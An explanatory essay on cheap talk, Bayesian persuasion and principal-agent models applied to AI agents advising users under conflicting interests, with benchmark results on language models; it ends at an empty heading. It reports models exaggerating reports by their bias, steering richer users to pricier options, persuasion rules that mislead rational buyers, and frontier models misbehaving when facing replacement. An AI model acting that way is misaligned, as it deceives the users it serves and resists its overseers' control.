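# Communication between a user and an AI agent that may be misinformed or have conflicting interests: cheap talk, persuasion and principal-agent models

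## The user's problem: advice that may be wrong or self-interested

People increasingly ask AI agents for help with matters the agent knows more about than they do, such as which insurance to buy, whether a contract is safe to sign, or whether a piece of code works. The agent may be mistaken, and it may also favour answers that serve somebody else, such as the company that runs it or an advertiser. Economists have long studied the same problem between people, such as investors and brokers, using several kinds of model. Models of cheap talk deal with advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and that nobody can verify. Models of persuasion deal with an informed party who decides beforehand what to disclose. Principal-agent models deal with a person who delegates a task and cannot fully observe how it is done. Researchers now apply all of these to language models.

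### The parties and what they know

The user is the person who needs information or a task done and who bears the result. Economists call this person the "receiver" or "principal". The agent, or "sender", is the AI system that advises or acts for the user. The provider is the firm that trains or runs the agent, and it may have interests of its own. The state is the fact that determines which choice is best, and the user does not observe it.

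*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) applies this scheme to a chatbot. Nature draws a state, the user and the agent each learn something about it, they exchange messages, and the user then acts. The user's payoff is determined by the action and the state, minus a penalty for the conversation. The agent's payoff depends only on the state and the transcript, because a deployed chatbot typically observes nothing beyond its conversations. What happens to the user afterwards therefore does not change the agent's payoff.

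The user has a prior, her probabilities for the state before she hears from the agent, and a posterior, her probabilities afterwards. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain fund suits her. The agent recommends the fund in 90 per cent of the cases where it suits her and 20 per cent of the cases where it does not. By Bayes' rule, her posterior after a recommendation is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27/0.41, or about 66 per cent. Now suppose the provider earns a commission and the agent recommends the fund in 80 per cent of the unsuitable cases instead of 20. Her posterior is then 0.27/0.83, or about 33 per cent, barely above her prior. Both agents word the recommendation identically, so the user cannot tell from the message alone which one she is dealing with.

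The agent's behaviour may in turn depend on how the user interprets it. Game theory models this mutual dependence as an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are each the best reply to the other. If the user buys only when the fund is more likely than not to suit her, there is an equilibrium in which the agent recommends every fund and the user ignores the recommendations, since neither gains by changing strategy alone. Real systems may never reach an equilibrium. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses an adviser that learns from payoff feedback while the user always gives the best reply. When their preferences differ, no stable outcome exists. The adviser's learning moves in cycles, which convey more information than theory predicts for any equilibrium of the one-shot game.

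Commitment means fixing a rule of behaviour in advance, in a way the other side can rely on. A provider would be committed if it published its agent's rule for recommending funds and let outsiders verify it. An ordinary chat agent composes its answer after it has seen the data, so *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) treats language-model advisers as a case of cheap talk. The human can also commit, as in the model in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), where the human designer commits to a schedule of rewards before the agent reports anything.

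### A savings decision

A user must choose, for example, what share of her savings to put in a fund. The best share is a number x between 0 and 1, and she regards every value as equally likely (a uniform prior). If she chooses a, her loss is (a − x)², so an error of 0.4 produces sixteen times the loss of an error of 0.1. The agent knows x but wants her to choose x + b, perhaps because its provider collects a fee on invested money. The agent's loss is (a − x − b)², where b is its bias.

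Without advice, her expected loss from choosing a is the variance of x plus the squared distance between a and the mean of x:

1/12 + (a − 0.5)²

She therefore picks 0.5 and loses 1/12, about 0.083, on average. With perfect advice she picks x and loses nothing. If she learns only whether x is above or below 0.5, she picks 0.75 or 0.25 and loses 1/48, about 0.021, on average. In each case her best choice is the posterior mean, the average value of x given what she has heard.

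Hasani Balyani and colleagues test language models on this game. Bergemann and colleagues use the same two loss functions, but in their version the designer may not know the size or even the direction of b. They rightly call the setting oversimplified, but it captures two things that matter in most advice: the right action depends on circumstances, and larger errors do more harm.

### Mistaken agents and conflicted agents

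An agent can fail the user because it is mistaken or because its goal differs from hers, and the harm can be the same. Suppose the user acts on exactly the number the agent reports. If the agent shares her goal but estimates x with a random error of standard deviation 0.1, her average loss is 0.01. Her loss is also 0.01 if the agent knows x but reports x + 0.1, except when x is near 1 and the agent can't exaggerate by the full 0.1.

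*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these kinds of error using the standard statistical identity that error equals bias squared plus variance. It treats bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance as inconsistent failure, closer to an industrial accident. This split is useful, but it doesn't exactly match the difference between conflict and error. For example, an agent whose only goal is the user's good has zero conflict of interest, but if it was trained on out-of-date returns, it might overstate x by 0.1 every time, which is a statistical bias of 0.1.

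The user can tell a mistaken agent from a conflicted one by how it responds to a remedy. Better data corrects the agent with out-of-date returns but does not remove a conflict of interest. If the user learns to subtract 0.1, the mistaken agent goes on reporting as before and her correction works, but a conflicted agent that anticipates the subtraction has a reason to add 0.2 instead. Language models do not necessarily exaggerate more to offset a correction. In the one-shot game that Hasani Balyani and colleagues set them, they mostly announced the true state plus their own bias, b. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports lay within 0.002 of that sum. A user who knows b can completely undo such an exaggeration by subtracting it, but an agent trained against users who do so might not stay this transparent.

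The agent may also be wrong about the user's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences, such as what that person would pay, in examples about flights, apartments and hotels. They found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function (a number attached to each option, higher for better) could reproduce. An agent that books a flight using such judgements can choose badly even if it has no conflicting interest. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the general point that even when principal and agent have identical goals, a gap in information can lead the agent to do what the principal does not want.

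### Where a conflict of interest comes from

The most visible source of conflicting interests is the provider's revenue. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) borrows the legal idea of a duty of loyalty, like the one a trustee owes. On its account, a developer has a conflict if it trains on engagement because engagement brings retention or sales, but not if it trains on signals that track the user's benefit. Correcting a particular bad behaviour doesn't remove the conflict, since the same developer makes the next decision under the same interest. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a monopoly platform. In its model, advertising may tilt a product comparison away from what the user needs, but advertising revenue can also make it profitable to serve people who would get no useful service under subscriptions alone.

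Advertising in ChatGPT reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports over 100,000 advertisers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence the assistant's answers. This is a claim about commitment in the sense above, and its value to a user depends on whether anyone outside the company can verify it.

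A sponsor can also supply the agent directly. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents that users open from an ad. According to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*, the company says these agents are clearly labelled and kept separate from ChatGPT's own responses. By November, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*, US online businesses could, without paying for an ad, publish an agent that speaks for the brand. With these agents, the user at least knows the direction of the bias b. Undisclosed commissions are a harder problem. *TourMart* (2026), a study of travel agents built on language models, points out that the usual measure of success, whether the traveller booked, does not distinguish a better match from a worse one that pays a higher commission. Simple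 countermeasures can still prevent some steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a thirty-token prompt from the user removed the effect in all of them, though the study singles out harmful sponsored products as an exception.

Finally, training can produce a goal that nobody intended. Immorlica and colleagues describe a mild version, which arises because developers typically evaluate a chatbot on how helpful its answers seem at the time. This may reward the chatbot for being convincing or for proposing something new. They construct an example in which a rational user gains nothing from such an agent because of the information it selects, even though everything it tells her is accurate. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses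 more drastic cases, including simulated tests in which frontier models turned to misaligned behaviour when they learned that they were about to be replaced.

### Whether an AI system has preferences

All of this assumes that we can speak of what an agent "wants". One defense is to take this talk literally. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts any internal picture of the world as a belief, and any internal goal state or ranking of possible outcomes as a desire. On these definitions, many AI systems plausibly have both, though whether a given system has stable internal states of this kind is largely an empirical question. Interpretationist philosophers require only that a thing can be suitably interpreted as having beliefs and desires. Critics object that a thermometer would then qualify. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett reply that the interpretation counts only when it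 explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

Economists can mostly avoid the dispute. On the "as if" reading, which Bergemann and colleagues set out, "preferences" is shorthand for coherent behaviour and doesn't require the agent to feel or intend anything. If an agent picks fund A over B, B over C, and A over C, we can assign the funds the values 3, 2 and 1 and describe the agent as maximizing that value. If it picks C over A instead, no assignment of values fits all three choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) states the general result that a utility function can represent any single transitive order.

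It does require coherence, which a language model's architecture does not guarantee. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the axioms of preference as restrictions to test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains and fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices in each domain. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines how choices deviate from a single ranking. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent, a single ranking with independent random noise implies that it chooses A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models tested broke this rule too often, and by too much, for any such ranking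 to explain. Both findings can hold, since a ranking may predict most choices well while the rest follow some other order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system but advises against reading them as proof of a stable utility function.

Agents also do not necessarily work harder for the outcomes they choose. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing and translation tasks, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was best. In 51.2 per cent of comparisons, blind judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly, a rate indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could evidently do better when prompted. These results give a user little reason to expect more effort from an agent in return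 for promising it something it appears to like. They do not show what rewards can do during training, when rewards alter the model itself.

### How far the principal-agent analogy goes

Rauba and colleagues argue that multi-agent AI systems, including those in which a human delegates to a model, should count as principal-agent problems whenever one side has private information and the goals diverge. They say an AI agent has private information because its context window contains material its principal has not seen, its reasoning is hard to read from its parameters, and its explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. In principal-agent theory, adverse selection is the problem of hidden information about what kind of agent one is dealing with, and moral hazard is the problem of hidden action after delegation. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal intended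 and the one she gets.

LaCroix accepts the structure but notes that human agents come with their own values, whereas an AI system has none until people give it an objective. Conflict arises because people cannot specify that objective completely and correctly. Bergemann and colleagues put more weight on training. They see an AI system's behaviour as an emergent by-product of training, and its preferences as unknown even to its designer. The difference matters little to a user facing a finished agent, because b has the same effect on her savings whether it came from a badly written objective or a quirk of training. It matters more for deciding who should fix the problem. LaCroix also points out that a system can perform well and transparently for the firm that deployed it and still be misaligned with the people it affects, so the user may be one principal among several.

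By contrast, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, assume no intentions or utility function and measure only inputs and outputs. They gave 13 models a fixed list of 200 options for flights, health insurance or graduate programmes, and access to the files of invented users, some rich and some poor, who made identical requests. The measure is the average price recommended to rich users minus the average price recommended to poor users. Eight of the models systematically steered richer users to more expensive options without being told to consider wealth. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the rich and $128 to the poor. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models.

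The method shows, without any theory of the agent's mind, that the agent did not follow an instruction, but it is less good at showing why. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the AI models interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user seems able to afford, in which case they would be misunderstanding the request rather than pursuing a rival interest. The users were also synthetic, and a more expensive recommendation may have suited those who stated no preference on price. A measured gap is also of limited use for predicting how an agent will behave when its information or rewards change. For example, withholding users' employment details sometimes widened the gap in insurance, by as much as 40 per cent. A model that includes the agent's preferences is meant to predict such responses, but it applies only if the agent behaves coherently enough.

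### What the user can do

A user can consider the agent's likely interests when interpreting its advice, check some of its claims, or ask other agents with different interests. She can also reward reports that prove accurate, restrict the choices open to an agent that acts for her, or pay according to results. She can discount a recommendation on her own, but she usually needs the provider's cooperation to change the rewards that shaped the agent.

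## Cheap talk: advice that costs nothing and cannot be checked

In the savings example, the agent wants the user to invest x + b instead of x. Its advice is cheap talk, so it binds nobody and can affect the outcome only by changing what she believes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that if the agent's interests are close enough to the user's, it can credibly tell her which range x lies in, but not the exact value.

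### Why the user cannot expect the exact number

Suppose b = 0.08 and the user believes whatever number the agent reports. An agent that sees x = 0.50 can report 0.58. The user then invests 0.58, and the agent's loss falls from 0.0064 to zero. So honest reporting is not the agent's best reply to a trusting user.

Subtracting 0.08 from every report also doesn't help the user, because the agent can add 0.16 instead. For the same reason, no language, whether it uses numbers or words, can let the user work out x exactly from each message. When x is 0.50, the agent could always send the message for 0.58 and get the investment it wants. It has no incentive to do so only when b = 0, in which case full honesty is an equilibrium.

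Vaguer messages can remain credible. Of two messages, the agent prefers the one that would lead to an investment closer to x + b. It therefore wants the higher investment whenever x + b is above the midpoint of the two, and the lower one otherwise. This gives a single cutoff between any two investments, so the states in which the agent steers the user to a given investment form an interval.

The advice also cannot be arbitrarily precise. The cutoff between two investments lies b below their midpoint. The agent's advice leads to the lower investment only in states below the cutoff, so a user who understands this will invest no more than the cutoff. The lower investment is therefore at least b below the midpoint, which puts the two at least 2b apart. With b = 0.08, credible recommendations cannot lead to two different investments less than 0.16 apart.

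### Why each interval is 4b longer than the one before

Even the simplest useful advice, whether x is above or below 0.5, is not credible when b = 0.08. A user who believed it would invest 0.75 if told "above" and 0.25 if told "below". An agent that sees x = 0.45 wants her to invest 0.53, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "above". It would do the same for every x between 0.42 and 0.5.

The dividing line has to lie where the agent gains nothing by switching messages. Put the line at t, with an interval of length L below it and one of length L′ above it. The user responds to either message by choosing the midpoint of the interval, so she invests L/2 below the line or L′/2 above it. An agent that sees exactly x = t wants t + b, and it is indifferent if the two investments are equally far from that point:

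L/2 + b = L′/2 − b

This gives L′ = L + 4b. The upper interval has to be longer so that an agent near the line that claims "high" makes the user invest more than the agent wants. With two intervals and b = 0.08, the upper one is 0.32 longer, which puts the line at 0.34. The user invests 0.17 or 0.67. An agent that sees 0.34 wants 0.42, which is 0.25 away from both investments.

The same condition holds at every dividing line, so with N intervals the lengths rise in steps of 4b. If the first has length ℓ, the lengths add up to 1 when

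Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since ℓ must be positive, N(N − 1) must be smaller than 1/(2b), so the largest possible N is the largest whole number below (1 + √(1 + 2/b))/2. At b = 0.08, for example, 1/(2b) is 6.25, so three intervals are possible (3 × 2 = 6) but four are not (4 × 3 = 12).

The user's loss follows from the lengths. If she knows only that x lies in an interval of length ℓ, her average loss there is ℓ²/12, and x falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Her overall loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals, which comes to

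1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were equally long. The second is the extra loss from the conflict of interest, which makes the intervals unequal.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Dividing lines | What the user invests | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 or 0.755 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.007, 0.18 or 0.673 | 0.0263 |
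| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.13 or 0.63 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.0833 |

Talk removes about 84 per cent of the loss she would have without advice at b = 0.04, and 58 per cent at b = 0.12. At b = 0.24 two intervals are still possible, but the lower one is only 0.02 long. At b = 0.25 the lower interval vanishes and the agent can convey nothing, even though the two parties still share much of their interest, since both want a larger investment when x is larger.

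The advice is most precise where it goes against the agent's interest. At b = 0.08, an agent can credibly tell the user to invest almost nothing, because an agent that wants her to invest more has little to gain by saying this falsely. The highest message, "more than 0.347", covers nearly two thirds of the scale, so she invests only 0.673 even if the best share is 0.95. The agent cannot help her by splitting this interval at its midpoint of 0.673, because if she believed the more precise advice, the agent would claim the upper half whenever x was above about 0.59.

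The agent is also worse off when it isn't believed. In each interval the user's choice is right on average, so the agent's loss equals hers plus b². At b = 0.08 the agent's loss is 0.0327, compared with 0.0064 if the user knew x exactly. Both would therefore gain if the provider could commit the agent to honest reports. If the agent made the investment itself, the user's loss would be only about b², or 0.0064, which is why economists also study delegation as an alternative to talk. If the agent could prove even part of what it says, its messages would no longer be cheap talk and this analysis would not apply.

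### Babbling and the other equilibria

The table lists the most informative equilibrium at each bias, but there are others. The earlier case of an agent that recommends every fund to a user who ignores it is a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to the state. A babbling equilibrium always exists, even when b = 0.

There is one equilibrium for each number of intervals, from one (babbling) up to the number in the finest partition. At b = 0.04 the user's loss is 0.0833 with one interval, 0.0224 with two, 0.0135 with three and 0.0132 with four. Most of the benefit comes from moving from one interval to two, and the fourth adds almost nothing.

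Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the agent learns the state both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. This is a good reason to use that equilibrium as the benchmark, but the parties may not reach it. Once the agent knows x, it may prefer to be ignored. For example, when b = 0.08 and x = 0.3, the agent wants an investment of 0.38, which is closer to the 0.5 that results from babbling than to the 0.18 that results from the three-interval equilibrium. A user who hears nothing useful from an agent cannot infer that its bias is large, because the two may have settled into an uninformative equilibrium.

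Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that partition equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands. The neat formulas depend on this example's uniform prior and squared losses. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies games with any finite number of states and actions. It shows that even deciding whether some equilibrium gives the receiver more than she could get without advice is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Finding the best equilibrium for the sender becomes manageable if the receiver has only two actions, such as buying a fund or not, or if the number of states is fixed.

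Babbling is sometimes the only possible outcome, for example when a commission makes the agent want the user to buy a policy whether or not it suits her. The agent will then send whichever message makes her more likely to buy, so no message can carry information. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a game in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more. The proof no longer holds if sending a message lowers some types' payoffs slightly more than others', and messages can then convey information.

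The savings agent differs from the commission seller because its preferred investment changes with x. An agent that earns the same commission on two funds falls between the two. It always wants a sale, so its advice to buy is uninformative, but it has no reason to mislead the user about which fund is better. *Private Languages* (2026) cites several models in which communicating about more than one dimension changes what a sender can credibly say.

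### People reveal more than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006). In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender. The sender could send any of these numbers or let the computer pick one at random from a set, which allowed the sender to be deliberately vague. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when their choice matched the secret number, and senders earned most when the receiver's choice was higher than the secret number by an amount d. No two people were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

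In theory, the sender can be fully honest in equilibrium when d is 0.5, because the next possible secret number is 2 away and a lie would overshoot what the sender wants. When d is 1.2 or 2, the sender can credibly distinguish two groups of numbers, and when d is 4, the only equilibrium is babbling. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the experiment.

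| Bias d | Secret number and message, predicted | Observed | Secret number and receiver's choice, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as interests diverged, which is what theory predicts. But senders revealed more than any equilibrium permits, except at the smallest bias, where theory allows full honesty. Receivers also relied on the messages too much. At a bias of d = 4, the correlation between message and choice was 0.54, while theory predicts zero.

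The additional information did not make the receivers better off. At d = 4 they averaged 65.8 points, although they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5. When the message was "5", the secret number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44 per cent of cases, since a sender who saw 1 wanted the receiver to choose 5. A receiver who knew this could have gained from the message, but one who believed it chose much too high.

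Cai and Wang explain the pattern by differences in how far people think ahead. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe what they are told. A more sophisticated sender, whom they call a liar, expects to be believed, so she reports the true number plus d, which is the choice she wants. A more sophisticated receiver, whom they call an inverter, expects this and subtracts d. About three quarters of the subjects fitted one of the types in this hierarchy. Average payoffs were close to the equilibrium values because the gains and losses from mismatched pairs largely cancelled out.

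Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among Taiwanese subjects. It is less clear whether over-communication lasts. Cai and Wang saw no clear learning effect over 31 rounds. In an experiment reported in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private information about their own preferences competed for one receiver. They also over-communicated at first, but exaggerated more and more until communication broke down.

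### Language models in the agent's role

In their benchmark, Hasani Balyani and colleagues set the bias b to 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Eight models played the agent. Four reason at length before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and four do not (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). The researchers gave each model the state, the bias and its own payoff rule, and asked it for one short message. They told the model to maximise its own payoff in one version of the prompt and stressed honesty in another. Including follow-up experiments, they made 39,569 calls to the models.

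The researchers scored how much each message revealed about the state, from 0 (unrelated to the state) to 1 (identifies the state). In the most informative equilibrium, the score falls from 0.53 at a bias of b = 0.01 to 0.18 at b = 0.12. The models' messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96. They became less informative as the bias grew, but only by about 0.17 for every 0.1 of bias, compared with 0.30 in theory.

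The models' messages were so informative because they mostly gave the state plus the bias, b, instead of an interval. The liars in Cai and Wang's experiment did the same, and it is the best reply to a user who takes the number at face value. The number is false whenever b is above 0, so calling this honesty would be misleading. The equilibrium message "more than 0.347" is true but far less useful.

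A user who knows b can subtract it from the agent's number, but one who takes the number at face value loses about b², which is 0.0064 at b = 0.08 and 0.0144 at b = 0.12. Even she does better than she would with an agent that played the most informative equilibrium, where she would lose 0.0263 and 0.0352 respectively.

Subtracting the wrong amount can be worse than subtracting nothing. If a user subtracts c from the reports of an agent whose bias is b, her loss is (b − c)², so the correction helps only when c lies between 0 and 2b. A user who subtracts 0.12 when the bias is 0.04 loses 0.0064, four times as much as a user who subtracts nothing. People make mistakes in both directions. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which receivers gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted information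 too strongly.

#### Could the models have been more strategic?

To test whether the models could play the equilibrium, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them that it consists of intervals and how many there are, but not where the dividing lines lie. The four reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models never did so in more than half a per cent of theirs. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with at least 84 per cent at every bias. At b = 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed two of its dividing lines at 0.1803 and 0.5118; the theoretical values are 0.18 and 0.51.

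The reasoning models may have recalled the answer rather than derived it, since the formula for the dividing lines is standard and very likely appears in their training data. As a control, the researchers told the models there were two more intervals than the given bias allows. A model that worked out the equilibrium should detect the error. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and named a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 often used the impossible number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". It may have computed the partition in the earlier test, or it may produce some partition for any number it receives.

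The models also had no incentive to adopt the equilibrium. The "user" was a statistical program, called a decoder, that learned which states each model's messages corresponded to. The decoder undoes any consistent exaggeration, so a model that reveals everything loses b². If the model switches to intervals, it loses b² plus the user's loss. At b = 0.08, the switch raises its loss from 0.0064 to 0.0327. Accordingly, the hint left the models worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The experiment shows that the models weren't vague unprompted, but it cannot show what they would do if vagueness reduced their loss.

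#### The decoder error

The researchers also reported that two errors in their analysis had together led them to misclassify the models. Their original decoder, which they had registered before the experiment, misread the interval messages that the models sent after the hint. A second program, which counted the intervals a model used, could never find more than two because its penalty for each additional interval was too large for numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers discovered the misclassification when they scored the text of the messages directly, without a fitted program. They also tested a decoder that relied only on sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. It made almost fully revealing messages look like babbling because embeddings do not preserve the value of a written number.

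These corrections make the main finding more credible, since anyone can read "0.58" in a message without a decoder. But this is a preprint about a very simple task, with one unknown number and no human users. Most importantly, the models' conflicting interest was just a sentence in the prompt. A model may treat such a sentence as part of an exercise, whereas commercial training could make it favor certain answers without any instruction. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how current models handle an assigned conflict of interest than of how an agent with a bias from training would advise its users.

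The models may have been open because they face some penalty for lying. *Private Languages* cites a 2009 result by the economist Navin Kartik that such a penalty can support more informative equilibria. Suppose an agent's penalty is k times the squared distance between its report and the truth, x, on a scale without end points. In one equilibrium, the agent reports x + b/k and the user subtracts b/k. With k = 1, the agent reports x + b, as the models did. Training for honesty might conceivably act as such a penalty, but the prompts imposed none, and the models may just as well have expected the user to believe them.

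### Agents that learn to talk through rewards

The benchmark tested already trained models in a single exchange. An agent that learns from the consequences of its advice may behave differently, and two studies of simple learning algorithms reach different conclusions. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated the game with a sender and a receiver that both learn by reinforcement, repeating what has worked before. The pair converged to equilibrium play, and their communication was less informative when the bias was larger. In the model of Calvano and colleagues, only the sender learns, and no equilibrium is stable when interests differ.

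The sender in that model keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each combination of state and message. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate for the current state and occasionally tries another at random. After each round in the simulations, it moves the estimate for the message it used 5 per cent of the way towards the payoff it received.

When b = 0, this process eliminates babbling. Suppose the agent happens to use one message slightly more often when x is 0.8. The user then invests slightly more after receiving that message. This suits the agent in that state, so it sends the message more often there and learns to avoid it in distant states. In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling and had 21 possible states, the agent always ended up providing at least 98 per cent of the benefit of full information.

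It did not reach 100 per cent, because the experiments that let the agent learn also make its messages less reliable. The user knows that any message might be a random trial, so she moves her investment a little towards 0.5. Even with no conflict of interest, the agent then learns to offset her caution by exaggerating, and states near the ends of the scale come to share messages.

With b at 0.1 or 0.2, the agent never settled on a fixed strategy. It used the same message for all states above some threshold. In each state below the threshold, it learned to send the message it had been using for a higher state, so the messages it sent kept moving up the scale. The lowest message eventually fell out of use, so the user treated it as almost uninformative and responded to it by investing close to 0.5. That response suited the agent in states near the middle, so it began using the message again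 there, and the cycle continued. Because the user adapted to every change, both parties did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

Given these results, the interval losses in the table above are an unreliable forecast for an agent that keeps learning. The user may lose less than the table shows, provided she adapts at least as fast as the agent. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver adapts more slowly than the sender, the sender would overcorrect and communication might collapse into babbling. They have not tested this, and their sender, which uses a table of 21 states, is much simpler than a language model.

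Reducing the randomness in the agent's choices very slowly during training almost always led to full honesty when interests were aligned, but it left the agent with lower payoffs when they differed. A provider that does not know whether its agent's goals match the user's therefore cannot pick one pace of reduction that is best in both cases.

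## Persuasion: choosing in advance what the user will learn

In cheap talk, the sender (here, the agent) sees the state and then picks whichever message serves it best. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the sender instead commits, before learning the state, to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver knows the rule. The sender can then steer even a receiver who reasons perfectly and understands its motives.

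### A rule that doubles the sales

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge applies equally well to a shop. Suppose a product suits the user with probability 0.3, and she buys it if she thinks the probability is at least 0.5. The agent knows whether it suits her and wants a sale either way. Without advice, she does not buy. If the agent always tells her the truth, she buys 30 per cent of the time.

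The agent can do better with a rule of recommending the product whenever it suits her and in 3/7 (about 43 per cent) of the cases where it does not. It then makes a recommendation with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Her posterior after a recommendation is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough for her to buy. If the agent does not recommend the product, she knows that it is unsuitable. She therefore buys 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as with an honest agent.

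The user gains nothing from this. Without the agent she never buys, which is the right decision in the 70 per cent of cases where the product is unsuitable. With the agent, she buys in all of the 30 per cent of cases where the product is suitable, but also in another 30 per cent where it is unsuitable. She rightly declines in the remaining 40 per cent, so she is again right 70 per cent of the time.

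No rule can sell more often than this, because the user's posteriors must average out to her prior whatever rule the agent chooses, a condition called Bayes plausibility. Here her posterior is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to the prior of 0.3. Since she needs a posterior of at least 0.5 to buy, she can buy at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 per cent of the time. An agent benefits from knowing the user's threshold for buying. If it knows that she buys at 0.4, it can sell 0.3/0.4 = 75 per cent of the time.

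The general method is called concavification. Let v(q) be the agent's expected payoff when the user's posterior is q. In the shop, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The most the agent can get from a user with prior p is

V(p) = max E[v(q)], over all distributions of posteriors with E[q] = p

On a graph of v, mixing two posteriors gives a point on the straight line between them. The best line here runs from a payoff of 0 at q = 0 to a payoff of 1 at q = 0.5, and its height at q = 0.3 is 0.6. In general, V is the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that never falls below v. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use this result to define how much a language model could gain by persuading, which is V(p) − v(p). The gain is zero if the user's prior is already 0.5 or more, since she then buys without advice.

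#### The savings decision with commitment

Commitment helps the user much more in the savings example. The agent's loss there is always hers plus b², so an agent that can commit does best by revealing x exactly, which reduces her loss to zero. The shop agent gains from keeping her uncertain because its payoff jumps at the point where she decides to buy. The savings agent's payoff has no such jump, and her errors add as much to its loss as to her own.

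#### If the user commits

The user can also try to move first. *Information Bargaining* (2025) treats the sender's commitment as a special case of arrangements in which either side can commit, so a receiver can commit to a rule for how she will respond. Suppose the user commits to buying only when her posterior probability that the product suits her is at least 0.9. Under its best rule, the agent then recommends 1 in 21 of the unsuitable products, and she buys a third of the time and decides correctly in about 97 per cent of cases. But her threat not to buy below 0.9 is hard to keep, because at a posterior of 0.6 she would rather buy. The commitment also works only if the agent's rule responds to her policy, and one customer among millions has little influence on how a provider trains its model.

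### Does an AI agent commit?

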